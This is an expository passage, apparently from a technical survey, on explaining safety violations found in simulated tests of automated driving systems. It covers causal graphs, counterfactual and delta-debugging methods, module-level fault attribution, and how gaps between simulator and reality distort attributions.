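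In tests of Baidu's Apollo, Causal-Fuzzer found an average of 98.4 violations in ten hours, against 42.4 for the best competing method. In the 2026 journal version, the figures are 96.5 and 66.9. When the researchers chose the NPC at random instead of using causal estimates, the average fell from 98.4 to 52.6. The estimates therefore help the search, but changing the nearest NPC might work as well. The researchers did not compare the two.

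They checked 200 of the graphs with DoWhy, a causal analysis library from Microsoft, and concluded that the graphs were accurate. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds:

- A permutation test compares a graph with versions of itself in which the variables have changed places. The average p-value was 0.001, so the learned graphs fit the data better than such scrambled ones. But the algorithm had chosen each graph to fit the same data, so this is a low bar.
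- A test of conditional independence also gave an average p-value of 0.001, which the paper counts in the graphs' favour. In the usual form of this test, a low value means that variables are associated although the graph makes them independent, which would count against the graph. The paper does not explain which hypothesis it tested.
- The mean squared error of the predictions was 0.112. For a variable that is "yes" 13% of the time, always predicting 0.13 would do equally well.
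- The estimated effects hardly changed when the researchers added a random variable or removed some of the data. A confounded estimate can be just as stable, because an irrelevant variable does not correct the confounding.

The algorithm, LiNGAM, also assumes linear relationships and continuous noise, but the variables here are all yes-or-no. Successive moments of one run are not independent observations either, since a car in a zone now will probably still be there a fraction of a second later.

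One published graph describes a collision in which an NPC car approaches from the right rear while the ego vehicle accelerates. The graph has an arrow from the acceleration to the collision, but according to the paper, the ego vehicle accelerated to get to safety. If so, the approaching car caused both the acceleration and the danger, as the hazard did in the braking example, and the acceleration may have made the collision less likely.

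### Graphs drawn by experts and graphs learned from data

An expert drawing a causal graph can include facts that a small data set might not reveal. In their graph of CARLA, Foster and colleagues made the inputs independent of each other because the tester chooses them. That assumption would have ruled out CART's arrow from road type to target speed. An expert can also include variables that nobody recorded, and so recognise when adjustment is impossible. But experts can overlook a mechanism, especially one caused by a bug.

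A learned graph can contain such mechanisms because it describes the system as it is, including its faults. This helps explain failures, but Foster and colleagues point out that it is a disadvantage for checking requirements, because a graph learned from a faulty system represents the fault as normal behaviour. If the graph instead describes the intended behaviour, an unexpected effect shows that either the graph or the system is wrong.

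The two approaches can also be combined. CART can accept a list of arrows that must or must not appear, although Giamattei and colleagues left this option out of their experiments to keep the process automatic. At a minimum, a tester can forbid arrows into parameters that were set at random and arrows from later events to earlier ones.

Data can contradict a causal graph wherever the graph lacks an arrow between two variables. For example, if a graph has no path between fog and steering, but the two are clearly associated in randomly generated runs, the graph is wrong. Data of this kind cannot disprove a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables, because such a graph does not rule out any pattern of associations.

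Agreement with the data does not prove a causal model correct either. Koopmann and colleagues give an invented example of two models in which heavy rain is equally frequent but has different causes. Comparing only how often it occurs would not reveal which model is wrong. Even two graphs that match on every association can predict different results for an intervention, and more runs of the same kind do not help tell them apart. CART learned the same graph from 100 tests as from 150, which the researchers take as a sign that it was close to the true one. But if a common cause is missing from its data, an algorithm can make the same mistake however many tests it is given.

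Simulator testers have an advantage over most users of causal models because they can often carry out the intervention. For the 1,000 search-generated runs, the plain comparison predicts a violation rate of 10% in clear weather, while the adjusted one predicts 50%. A hundred new cut-in runs in clear weather, with a narrow gap randomly assigned to half of them, would quickly show which prediction is right. Intervening is harder for variables inside the ADS, such as when it detects a vehicle, because the tester would have to modify the software to set them. Estimates for these variables may have to rely on the graph.

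## Explaining a single failing run

After a collision, an engineer may want to know what change to that run would have prevented it. To find out, the engineer replays the scenario with one or more parameters changed and looks for the smallest change that removes the violation. Computer scientists call the altered run a counterfactual. Averages over many runs, including average causal effects, can't show what would have prevented a particular collision.

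### Necessary and sufficient causes

Take the run of the cut-in example in which all three conditions are present.

| Change to the run | Violation |
|---|---|
| Remove the cut-in | no |
| Widen the gap | yes |
| Clear the fog | yes |
| Widen the gap and clear the fog | no |

The cut-in was necessary for this violation. The violation also required at least one of the narrow gap and the fog, so those two were necessary as a pair but not individually. In general, a set of conditions is necessary in a given run if removing all of them prevents the violation but removing only some does not.

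To find which conditions were sufficient, the engineer starts from a run with none of them and adds them. A set of conditions is sufficient if it produces the violation with all the others absent and no smaller subset does. A cut-in with either a narrow gap or dense fog is sufficient for a violation.

An engineer can use a sufficient set to reproduce a failure, for example by keeping a cut-in and dense fog, varying everything else, and collecting more failures of the same kind. Two different sufficient sets may indicate two defects, such as the weak tracker and the late-braking planner described earlier. A developer who repairs only the tracker and reruns the original scenario will still see a collision, and may discard a good repair. A run with a cut-in, dense fog and a wide gap tests the tracker repair separately from the planner defect.

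Necessary sets are useful for avoiding a failure. An operator who can't prevent cut-ins would have to deal with both the gap and the fog to make this run safe.

If adding a condition never prevents a violation, the engineer can derive the necessary sets from the sufficient ones. Each necessary set is a minimal set that includes at least one condition from every sufficient set. Here, the cut-in belongs to both sufficient sets, while the gap belongs to one and the fog to the other. The cut-in alone is therefore one necessary set, and the gap and fog together are another. This method only works if the engineer knows every sufficient set. The assumption about added conditions can also fail, as it did in the *Paracosm* experiment, where fog prevented collisions.

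With numeric parameters, which change is "smallest" depends on how each parameter is scaled. Suppose either widening the gap by 0.3 metres or slowing the NPC by 1 metre per second would prevent a collision. If the tester varied the gap over a 2-metre range and the speed over a range of 10 metres per second, these changes are 15% and 10% of their ranges, so the change in speed is smaller. If the gap's range was 4 metres instead, its change is 7.5%, so the change in the gap is smaller.

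### Finding the obstacles that mattered

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) applies these definitions to a car that a neural network steers around obstacles on a track. In one example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient for the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore doesn't prevent the crash, but removing both 1 and 3 does.

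With 19 obstacles, there are 524,288 possible selections to remove. The researchers search for a necessary set in four steps:

1. Remove 50 random selections of obstacles, one selection per run, and note which removals change the outcome.
2. Give each obstacle a degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest selection that contains it and changed the outcome.
3. Starting with the obstacle with the highest responsibility, remove more and more obstacles until the outcome changes.
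4. Look for a smaller set among the removed obstacles that also changes the outcome.

In the cut-in run with all three conditions, the cut-in has a responsibility of 1, and the gap and the fog have 1/2 each.

The researchers tested the method on 1,500 failing scenarios with 15 to 19 obstacles, using a simple simulator called LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive. They compared it with trying every removal in order of size. Their method took fewer runs on every track, but the reduction varied widely. On one LiteRacer track with 15 obstacles, the average fell from 161 runs to 52, while on a MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles it fell only from 340 to 324. The hardest setting took 2,305 runs per explanation. At 13 minutes per run, as in the CARLA experiments described earlier, 52 runs would take about 11 hours on one machine and 2,305 would take about three weeks.

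The method counts a crash as avoided if the car no longer hits the same obstacle, even if it hits another one instead. An engineer who wants a safe run should require that the altered run pass. The method also tests each removal with only one run, which is reasonable in MetaDrive, where few scenarios are flaky, but would be unreliable in CARLA. Yaacov and colleagues only remove obstacles, so anyone who applies the method to weather must first decide what should replace a condition such as fog.

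### Counterfactual inputs and success conditions

Some failures depend on when an input changes as well as on its value. Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, present a tool for such cases called DeCaF. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery.) DeCaF describes each input by its values at regular intervals, such as seven throttle settings over 50 seconds. It works as follows:

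1. Search for failing tests, and label each test as a pass or a fail.
2. Train a model to predict the verdict from the input values.
3. For each failing test, use the model to find similar inputs that should pass, and run them in the simulator to check.
4. Fit a decision tree to these counterfactuals to obtain a success condition, such as "the lead car never brakes harder than 0.5 metres per second squared in the first 5 seconds".

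Ghazal and colleagues call the model in step 2 causal, but it learns only correlations. This does little harm in step 3, because the simulator's result determines whether each counterfactual holds.

DeCaF was tested on models of an automatic transmission, an adaptive cruise control, and five cars following one another. The tests included 402 failures. The table shows results for each of three ways of finding the counterfactuals, averaged over the three systems.

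| How DeCaF finds counterfactuals | Failing tests repaired | Changes that proved necessary | New tests meeting the success condition that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest passing tests, with a model tree | 82% | 55% | 71% |
| Genetic algorithm, with a random forest | 70% | 72% | 69% |
| Random search, with a model tree | 55% | 86% | 89% |

The researchers called a change to an input "necessary" for the repair if the failure came back when they restored only that input's original values. The method in the top row repairs the most tests but explains their failures least precisely. For the transmission and the cruise control, its counterfactuals changed every value of the input, so an engineer has a similar test that passes but doesn't know which differences mattered.

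The example in the paper has the same problem. The transmission's engine speed exceeds its limit of 4,750 revolutions per minute within the first 10 seconds. The counterfactual reduces the throttle at the start, but it also changes the brake after about 17 seconds and the throttle after about 36 seconds. If the requirement covers only the first 10 seconds, the two later changes cannot have helped to meet it.

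The success conditions are also less reliable than they look. For the cruise control, only 57% of new tests that met the top method's conditions passed, even though these tests differed from the counterfactuals only in the values DeCaF had changed. Engineers should therefore test a condition on new runs before using it as an operating limit.

Yaacov and colleagues compared their own method with the version of DeCaF in the top row. They used a third of a 400-run budget to find necessary sets of obstacles, and the rest to move only those obstacles. In LiteRacer, both their method and random changes to obstacle positions always avoided the original crash, while DeCaF sometimes failed. The main advantage of their method was its smaller changes. On one track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scenario was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random changes. In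 MetaDrive, their method also avoided the crash more often than either alternative.

### Delta debugging when results vary

Delta debugging removes parts of a failing test until only what is needed for the failure remains. In the cut-in run, an engineer might first remove the cut-in, see the violation disappear, and put it back. The violation still occurs with a wider gap, so the gap stays wide. Clearing the fog then removes the violation, so the fog stays. The remaining conditions, a cut-in with fog, are one set sufficient to cause the violation. If the engineer had cleared the fog before widening the gap, the result would have been a cut-in with a narrow gap, so it's worth repeating the procedure in a different order.

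This reasoning assumes that a test always gives the same verdict. If a reduced test fails in only half of its runs, a single pass may lead the engineer to put back something irrelevant. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* replaces the single run with a statistical comparison. The basic version works like this:

1. Run the original test repeatedly, group similar failures, and choose the most common group.
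2. Cut off everything after the failure, then remove the first half of what remains.
3. Run the shortened test 30 times. Accept it if it fails about as often as the original or more often, and if its failures resemble those in the chosen group.
4. If the test is accepted, shorten it further. Otherwise, restore part of what was removed.

A faster version first runs each shortened test only once. If the failure is similar enough to the original ones, it continues shortening and does the 30 runs later, returning to an earlier test if they don't confirm the result. A third version starts from a moment when the system is stable, such as when all the lifts in a building are standing still with their doors open.

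The researchers tried these algorithms on a lift control system and on a small rover that steers by camera. The lift tests covered whole days with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers. The faster version had a lower median running time than the basic one in all six lift tests and on all three rover circuits, but the difference was statistically significant in only three of these nine cases. It also shortened the tests more, and that difference was significant in five cases. Starting from a stable state helped in one lift test but added about 43 minutes in another.

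The shortened tests also reproduced the failure more often than the originals did. On two of the rover circuits, the tests shortened by the faster version had a median reproduction rate of 100%. The researchers suggest that a shorter run has fewer chances to diverge for irrelevant reasons. Selection may explain part of the increase, because the algorithm rejects shortened tests that fail less often than the original.

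Neither system is an ADS, and the method may need changes to work on one. The algorithms shorten a test by starting it later, which for the rover means placing it further along the circuit with the right heading. An ADS also stores how other vehicles have moved. If a defect depends on that history, a late start may remove the failure even though the earlier traffic was irrelevant. The method is also slow. Thirty 13-minute runs of a single shortened test take 6.5 hours.

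### What the parameters leave out

Even a perfect list of necessary and sufficient conditions for a violation describes only the scenario, but a developer has to repair the software. In 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) summarises the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The software detected her 5.2 seconds before the collision but classified her as a stationary vehicle. With 1.5 seconds left, she was in the car's lane and the software classified her as an unknown stationary object, so it planned a path around her current position. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement,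 so it did not predict that she would keep walking.

If a tester had simulated many such crossings and ranked the scenario parameters, the bicycle might well have come first. That ranking would have been correct, but the developer could not have learned from it whether to train the classifier on people pushing bicycles, keep the record of movement when the classification changes, or make the planner slow down for objects it cannot identify. The choice matters because keeping the record could also help with other road users who are hard to classify, including ones the tester never simulated.

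### Replacing one module at a time

Wan and colleagues look for the faulty module by testing in a simulator what would have happened if a module had worked perfectly. The simulator has data on where every road user is and where it will go, so it can supply correct outputs in place of those from perception, prediction or localisation. It can also move the car exactly along the planned path, which is equivalent to a perfect control module.

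There is no perfect planner to substitute, so the method tests the planner by elimination. It replaces all the other modules with perfect versions and reruns the scenario. If the violation still occurs, the method attributes it to the planner and reports the first planned path that breaks a rule. Otherwise, it replaces the other modules one at a time until the violation disappears. It then searches for the last moment at which correct output from the faulty module would still have prevented the violation, so that the developer knows which output to inspect.

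The researchers tested the method on eight real bugs in Baidu's Apollo and on faults they inserted into each module. It identified the right module every time, and the right output in every case except one of the inserted control faults. Analysing a planner bug took 2 to 4 minutes, and analysing the one real perception bug took 17. But the other seven real bugs were all in the planner, so a method that always chose the planner would also have been right on those seven. The inserted faults are better evidence that the method can tell the modules apart, although they may be simpler than real ones.

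The method assumes that only one module is at fault. Wan and colleagues defend this with figures for Waymo's cars, which drove up to 18,000 miles between interventions by the safety driver. They argue that if one fault appears that rarely, two at once should be extremely rare. But the argument holds only if the faults are independent and the scenarios are ordinary. Test generators look for unusual scenarios, and a single difficult one can expose two faults.

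Suppose again that both the tracker and the planner are defective. In the cut-in run with all three conditions, the car still crashes with perfect perception because the gap is narrow, so the method attributes the crash to the planner and misses the tracker's defect. The engineer can avoid this by first reducing the run to its sufficient sets and then analysing each separately. The foggy cut-in with a wide gap then points to perception, and the clear cut-in with a narrow gap points to the planner.

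### From a red truck to a braking threshold

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) changes the settings of the ADS as well as its surroundings. After replaying an accident, the tool looks for the smallest change to nearby vehicles, objects or weather that prevents the accident. It then compares the messages that the modules exchanged in the accident with those in the safe run, and finds the module whose output diverged first. Finally, it restores the original surroundings and looks for the smallest change to that module's settings that prevents the accident. The car must drive almost exactly as it originally did until shortly before the accident, since otherwise the tool could prevent every collision by keeping the car parked.

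The table gives four of the results for Apollo and for LAV, a research system.

| Failure | Change to the surroundings | Change to a setting |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo treats a slowly moving car as stationary and hits it | Car's speed from 0.98 to 1.2 m/s | Speed limit for "stationary" from 0.99 to 0.50 m/s |
| Apollo stops behind two stopped vehicles despite having room to pass | One vehicle moved by 5 cm | Safety margin at the side from 0.6 to 0.2 m |
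| LAV brakes suddenly in a roundabout because of a red truck | Truck removed | Braking threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 |
| LAV brakes for a traffic light meant for another road | Light changed from red to green | Braking threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 |

In the roundabout, a neural network estimates a probability of about 0.2 that the car should brake, because the red truck looks a little like a red light. LAV brakes whenever this probability exceeds 0.1, so the truck triggers braking. The tool identifies the threshold as the wrong setting.

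But even if changing a setting prevents the accident, that setting is not necessarily the defect. With a threshold of 0.9, LAV would ignore the wrong traffic light, but it might also drive through red lights to which the network assigns a probability of 0.8. The researchers tested the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original scenarios and found that the car completed its task more often than before. But these versions are unlikely to include many red lights that the car should obey. Feng and colleagues say that the tool helps to tune settings, not to fix them, and that a person must still work out why the accident happened.

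In a test on 144 accidents from earlier research, sorted into 12 types, the tool found the known wrong setting for 10 of the types. The other two types involved missing features. In one, another vehicle hit the stationary ego vehicle from the side or behind, and in the other, there was no drivable route to the destination. No setting could have prevented these accidents. Nor could a setting prevent accidents caused by an error in the code that no setting controls, so the tool's success rate gives little evidence of how well it would handle such bugs.

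Identifying the module first makes the search feasible. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and each of its four main modules has between 5% and 20% of them. When the researchers searched all the settings at once, they found no solution within 12 hours.

### Explaining a recording without rerunning it

Sometimes an engineer has only a recording and can't run the scenario again. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *ACAV*, analyse the messages that Apollo's modules exchanged before an accident. Their tool discards the parts of the recording that seem irrelevant, then uses rules from California's traffic laws and driver's handbook to pick out risky moments. Because the recording shows where every vehicle went next, the tool can compare the prediction at each of these moments with what actually happened. It checks for errors in this order:

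1. Did the ADS wrongly decide to ignore the other vehicle?
2. Did it predict the wrong path for that vehicle?
3. Did it make a bad decision, such as overtaking at a junction?
4. Did it plan an unsafe speed?
5. Did the car fail to follow a safe plan?

In one recording, Apollo overtook a car at a junction after failing to predict the path of a second car. By the time it predicted that path correctly and decided to yield, it was travelling at 39 km/h and was less than 14 metres away. The tool cut this recording from 17 seconds to 4 and listed errors in prediction, planning and control.

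The tool found at least one error in 103 of 110 accident recordings (94%), but this doesn't show how often it was right. Its most common finding, that the car failed to follow its plan, also occurred 103 times. That finding probably appeared in every recording in which the tool found an error, so it helps little in telling one accident from another. A better test used 1,206 recordings from versions of Apollo with inserted faults. The tool correctly identified the causal events in 96% of the accidents due to prediction faults and 86% of those due to planning faults.

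Sun and colleagues don't check whether correcting an error would have prevented the accident. An ADS may predict a path wrongly and then collide for another reason. If the scenario can be rerun, replacing the suspect module's output is a stronger test.

### Explanations from language models

A language model can read the log of a failing run and write a plausible explanation within seconds. The engineer should treat that explanation as a hypothesis and work out what it predicts about a new run. For the cut-in run with all three conditions, a model might write that the collision happened because the tracker lost the other car in the fog. The log may confirm that the tracker lost the car, but the explanation also predicts that clearing the fog would prevent the collision. The collision still happens without the fog, so the explanation is wrong.

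DeCaF also describes its results in plain language, for example that the throttle changed from 0.2 to 0.8 between 50 and 100 seconds. It has already simulated the change, so the engineer knows that the altered test passes, whereas a language model's explanation is unverified until someone runs the test.

One rerun is not enough if the scenario is flaky. Suppose a scenario fails half the time, and a language model generates ten explanations, all of them wrong. The engineer tests each explanation by making the change it suggests and running the scenario three times. The scenario has a 12.5% chance of passing all three runs after each change, so there is a 74% chance that at least one change will appear to have fixed the problem. The engineer should repeat the most promising change many more times, alongside new runs of the original scenario.

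## How the simulator itself can produce a wrong attribution

All of these methods measure a parameter's influence inside a simulator. If the simulator models a parameter badly, the parameter's measured influence will be wrong, however carefully the tester plans the runs and does the calculations.

Suppose the real system behaves as in the cut-in example, but fog in the simulator has no effect on the sensors. A simulated violation then requires both a cut-in and a narrow gap, so the violation rate is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 instead of 3/8. The variance of the outcome is 3/16. The cut-in and the gap each account for 1/16 on their own, so each has a first-order index of 1/3.

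| | Real system: first-order / total | Simulator: first-order / total |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| Narrow gap | 0.07 / 0.27 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| Dense fog | 0.07 / 0.27 | 0 / 0 |

The calculation is correct, but it leads engineers to conclude that fog is harmless, and more runs would only make them more confident. Other methods would give the same result, since the fog column would not help a classifier predict collisions, and clearing the fog in a replay would never prevent one.

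The gap's index is also wrong, even though the simulator models the gap correctly. Preventing narrow gaps would eliminate every violation in the simulator, but in reality a violation would still occur whenever a cut-in coincided with dense fog, so the violation rate would be 1/4.

A simulator can also mislead by making an effect too weak. Suppose all foggy cut-ins with a wide gap would end in a violation in reality, but only half do in the simulator. The average effect of fog then falls by half, from 25 to 12.5 percentage points, but its first-order index falls by nearly three quarters, from 0.07 to 0.02, because the index depends on the square of the effect.

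*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator misses failures that occur in reality, from false alarms, when it reports failures that don't. The fog example is a case of false confidence. If the camera software classified simulated raindrops as obstacles, the false alarms would lead the analysis to overstate rain's effect on safety violations.

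### A risk model that ignores the weather

*Deriving Environmental Risk Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles From Simulated Trips* (Anih, Kolekar and colleagues, 2023), an insurance study, shows how this can happen. The researchers ran two driving systems in CARLA, OpenPilot, which assists a human driver, and Pylot, a research system with a higher level of automation. They varied the road, traffic, number of pedestrians, weather (four types) and lighting (three types). Their risk score for each stretch of road was the sum of harsh acceleration and the inverses of the time to collision and the time gap to other vehicles. They then trained a model for each system to predict this score and ranked the features by importance.

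| Rank | OpenPilot | Pylot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | junction | junction |
| 2 | number of lanes | traffic flow |
| Little or no effect | weather, lighting | weather, lighting |

The researchers cite evidence that weather and lighting both matter for real automated vehicles, and call their contrary result a limitation of their simulation data. They suggest that the simulated sensors may have been unrealistically perfect or the weather effects too weak. The simulated traffic also behaved the same in all weather, whereas a real driver who follows too closely is more likely to hit the car ahead on a wet road. Neurohr's near-zero estimate for rain, also from CARLA, had a similar explanation.

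The usual checks would not have revealed the problem. On test data, the models' squared errors were 25% lower for OpenPilot and 52% lower for Pylot than those from always predicting the average risk. But the test data came from the same simulator, so ignoring the weather did not increase the models' error. The researchers also compared the simulated traffic with measurements from a real motorway and found similar relationships between density, speed and flow. That comparison supports the traffic model but does not test how rain affects a camera.

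Anih and colleagues intended to use such a model on real roads, with live traffic and weather data. But a model trained on these simulations would give almost the same risk score in a storm as in sunshine.

The difference between the two systems is also uncertain. OpenPilot drove mainly on motorways, and the researchers excluded every road on which it crashed in clear daylight without traffic. Pylot drove on all the roads. Which parameter ranks second for each system may therefore reflect the choice of roads as much as the driving system.

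### Finding the weak parts of a sensor model

Sensitivity analysis can also be applied to the simulator. Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2020), in *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing*, asked which parts of a radar model matter most for its agreement with real measurements. They worked in four steps:

1. Park a car with a radar sensor, drive another car in a figure of eight in front of it, and record both the radar data and the car's exact position.
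2. Recreate the drive in CARLA with a simulated radar.
3. Feed the real and the simulated data to the same algorithm, which groups radar detections into objects, and measure the distance between the two estimated positions of the car.
4. Repeat the simulation with different settings of the radar model, and calculate how much each setting contributes to the variation in that distance.

The radar model starts from the standard equation for the power of the returning signal:

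received power = P G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴ L)

Here P is the transmitted power, G the antenna gain, λ the wavelength, R the distance to the object and L the loss within the radar system. The radar cross-section σ measures how strongly the object reflects the signal. The model compares the received power with the noise and converts the ratio into a probability of detection. Radar systems usually require a stronger signal in rain to avoid false detections, so a model that leaves this out of the conversion would make rain look less important than it is.

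The simulation differed most from the real measurements when the car turned and when the radar was behind it. Ngo and colleagues suspect the antenna model and the cross-section model, which treated the front and rear of the car as equally reflective. In the sensitivity analysis, none of the six settings dominated, and they interacted so strongly that the researchers concluded none could be neglected.

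The interactions may be weaker than they seem. The model draws detections at random, and this kind of noise inflates total indices. The study also used only 390 samples for six settings. In the equation, 1 decibel more system loss has the same effect as 1 decibel less cross-section. The researchers varied both over a range of 20 decibels, so the two should have had equal indices. But when the outcome was the largest distance in each run, the loss had a relatively high index and the cross-section had the lowest. Either there were too few samples, or the simulator applied the two settings differently.

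Ngo and colleagues also suspect that their upper limit for the system loss was too high. A range of 20 decibels is a factor of 100 in power. Since received power falls with the fourth power of distance, this changes the distance at which the radar receives a given signal by a factor of 3.2. The range of values chosen for a sensor setting therefore affects its importance, just as it does for a scenario parameter.

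The analysis helps the tester identify attributions that may be wrong, although it cannot directly show how wrong an attribution to rain or distance would be. A scenario parameter's index is less trustworthy if the parameter acts through a part of the sensor model that fits the measurements poorly.

### The same tests in two simulators

Running the same tests in a second simulator can also reveal simulator errors. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, did this with two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, a system that detects pedestrians and warns the driver but does not brake. A car drove along a straight street while a pedestrian crossed from the right, and a search varied five parameters: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. A run counted as a violation if the car and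 the pedestrian collided or nearly did without PeVi detecting the pedestrian.

The search produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, with almost the same number of violations, 229 in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. But when the researchers trained a decision tree on each set, the trees linked the violations to different parameters. In PreScan, 181 of the violations occurred at car speeds above 18.9 metres per second. In Pro-SiVIC, most violations involved a pedestrian with a direction of at least 100.5° and a speed of at least 1.17 metres per second. An engineer with only the first tree might limit the car's speed, while one with only the second might collect more images of pedestrians walking in certain directions.

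In both simulators, every run in which the car drove at 20 metres per second or more ended in a violation. No other condition was consistently linked to violations in both.

The simulators may not be the only cause of this disagreement. Each tree describes the scenarios from a separate search, and two searches can concentrate on different regions even in the same simulator. In the next experiment, the researchers made a fairer comparison by running each set of scenarios in the other simulator. "Safe" here includes runs in which PeVi detected the pedestrian but the car still hit them.

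| Scenarios | Violations that remained violations | Safe runs that remained safe |
|---|---|---|
| From PreScan, rerun in Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34%) | 133 of 171 (78%) |
| From Pro-SiVIC, rerun in PreScan | 212 of 236 (90%) | 164 of 164 (100%) |

The verdict stayed the same in 94% of the scenarios from Pro-SiVIC but only 53% of those from PreScan. A tester who checked only one direction could have concluded that the simulators agree well or poorly, depending on the direction.

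Of the 151 violations from PreScan that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, they still came close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian. The first group suggests that the simulators move cars and people differently. The second may come from differences in the simulated sensors or the pedestrian's appearance. PreScan's pedestrian was a man who swung his arms as he ran, and Pro-SiVIC's was a woman in different clothes who ran like a sprinter.

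How well the simulators agreed also depended on the measure. The smallest distance between the pedestrian and PeVi's warning area differed by 1 metre or less in 87% of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios rerun in PreScan, but the time to collision differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49% of them. The time to collision came from the simulated sensor, and the software recorded 4 seconds whenever the sensor missed the pedestrian or the pedestrian stayed far away. Borg and colleagues therefore recommend measures that depend as little as possible on the simulator's sensor models. For an attribution, this means calculating the outcome from the vehicles' true positions, while the ADS still receives the simulated sensor data.

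### From the simulator to a test track

A comparison of two simulators can't show which one is closer to reality. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated tests with tests of a real car running Baidu's Apollo on a track in California. They built a detailed copy of the track in the LGSVL simulator. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. The three parameters are when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate.

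The researchers simulated 1,294 concrete scenarios. About 2% broke the safety rule, which required more than 2.5 metres between the centre of the car and the pedestrian. They chose seven scenarios to test on the track and ran each two to five times with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in the simulator | Scenarios | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
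| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe scenarios | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Five of the eight track runs (62.5%) of scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and one ended in a collision with the dummy. Of the runs of scenarios that were safe in simulation, 93.3% remained safe. This is encouraging for testers who need to choose which scenarios are worth expensive track time. But the eight runs of unsafe scenarios came from only two scenarios, and even if the runs were independent, the true share that are unsafe on the track could be anywhere from about 25% to 91%.

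The results also varied between runs of the same scenario. In one that was unsafe in the simulator, with a minimum distance of 2.23 metres, the distance on the track ranged from 2.06 to 6.19 metres. Fremont and colleagues list several possible reasons for such differences:

- The car may have started from a slightly different place because of GPS error.
- A person started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown, because the equipment could not do it automatically.
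- The simulated lidar produced fewer points than the real one, and the camera images were artificial.
- Apollo ran on different hardware in the car, which can change its timing.
- The simulator may have modelled the movement of the car or the pedestrian incorrectly.

The researchers re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the parameter values that had actually occurred on the track, to separate errors in carrying out the test from errors in the simulator. The simulated paths still differed much more from the real path than from each other. The simulated car also turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not correctly model a slight uphill slope.

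For attribution, the causes of the failures matter more than the safe-or-unsafe verdicts. The researchers examined the six unsafe track runs and suspected a perception failure in one, a prediction failure in another and a planning failure in the other four. In one of two unsafe runs of the same scenario, Apollo stopped detecting the pedestrian dummy for at least a second and the car hit it. In the other, perception worked, but Apollo kept switching between yielding and going first. Both runs were unsafe, as the simulator had predicted, but they point to different defects. A simulator can correctly predict that a run will be unsafe and still lead engineers to fix the wrong defect.

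The track tests don't validate a ranking of the three parameters either. The researchers chose seven scenarios by hand and left out a group of unsafe ones with late starts, which were hard to reproduce with their equipment. Testing a ranking would have required changing one parameter at a time on the track and comparing its effect with the simulated one. Each run took 10 to 15 minutes, and about eight people set up the equipment, so this would have taken a lot of staff time.

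Later work has tried to find out which part of the simulation causes the differences. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), the researchers replaced simulated parts with real ones in stages, using a small model car on indoor tracks:

1. Simulate both the car and its sensors.
2. Drive the real car, but give the driving software simulated sensor data.
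3. Drive the real car with real sensor data, and insert virtual obstacles into it.
4. Drive the real car with real sensor data and real obstacles.

A difference between the first two stages points to how the simulator models the car's movement, and one between the second and third points to the sensor data. The sensors accounted for more of the difference in behaviour than the car's movement did, and the third stage reproduced real failures best. This is a reason to be particularly cautious about parameters that act through the sensors, such as fog and lighting. However, the tests were indoors, with stationary obstacles, so they don't show how large the error would be for weather or traffic.

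Few studies measure the gap between simulation and reality at several points between the sensors and the final verdict. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies of this gap, and only 61 of them report more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Even these 61 don't necessarily show that a particular difference changed a verdict. A simulated image may look wrong to a person without affecting the ADS, and a tiny difference in timing may decide whether the ADS brakes.

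### Road users that do not react

In many simulated tests, the other road users follow a script. Li and colleagues, for example, define a test case as the ego vehicle's starting state and a complete sequence of states for the objects around it. Since the sequence is fixed in advance, a road user that follows it can't respond to what the ego vehicle does.

Real drivers often prevent collisions that someone else has nearly caused. A driver who begins to cut in may notice that the other car is not making room and return to their lane, but a scripted NPC continues into the side of the ego vehicle. The collision is then associated with the cut-in, although it also required the NPC not to react to the ego vehicle.

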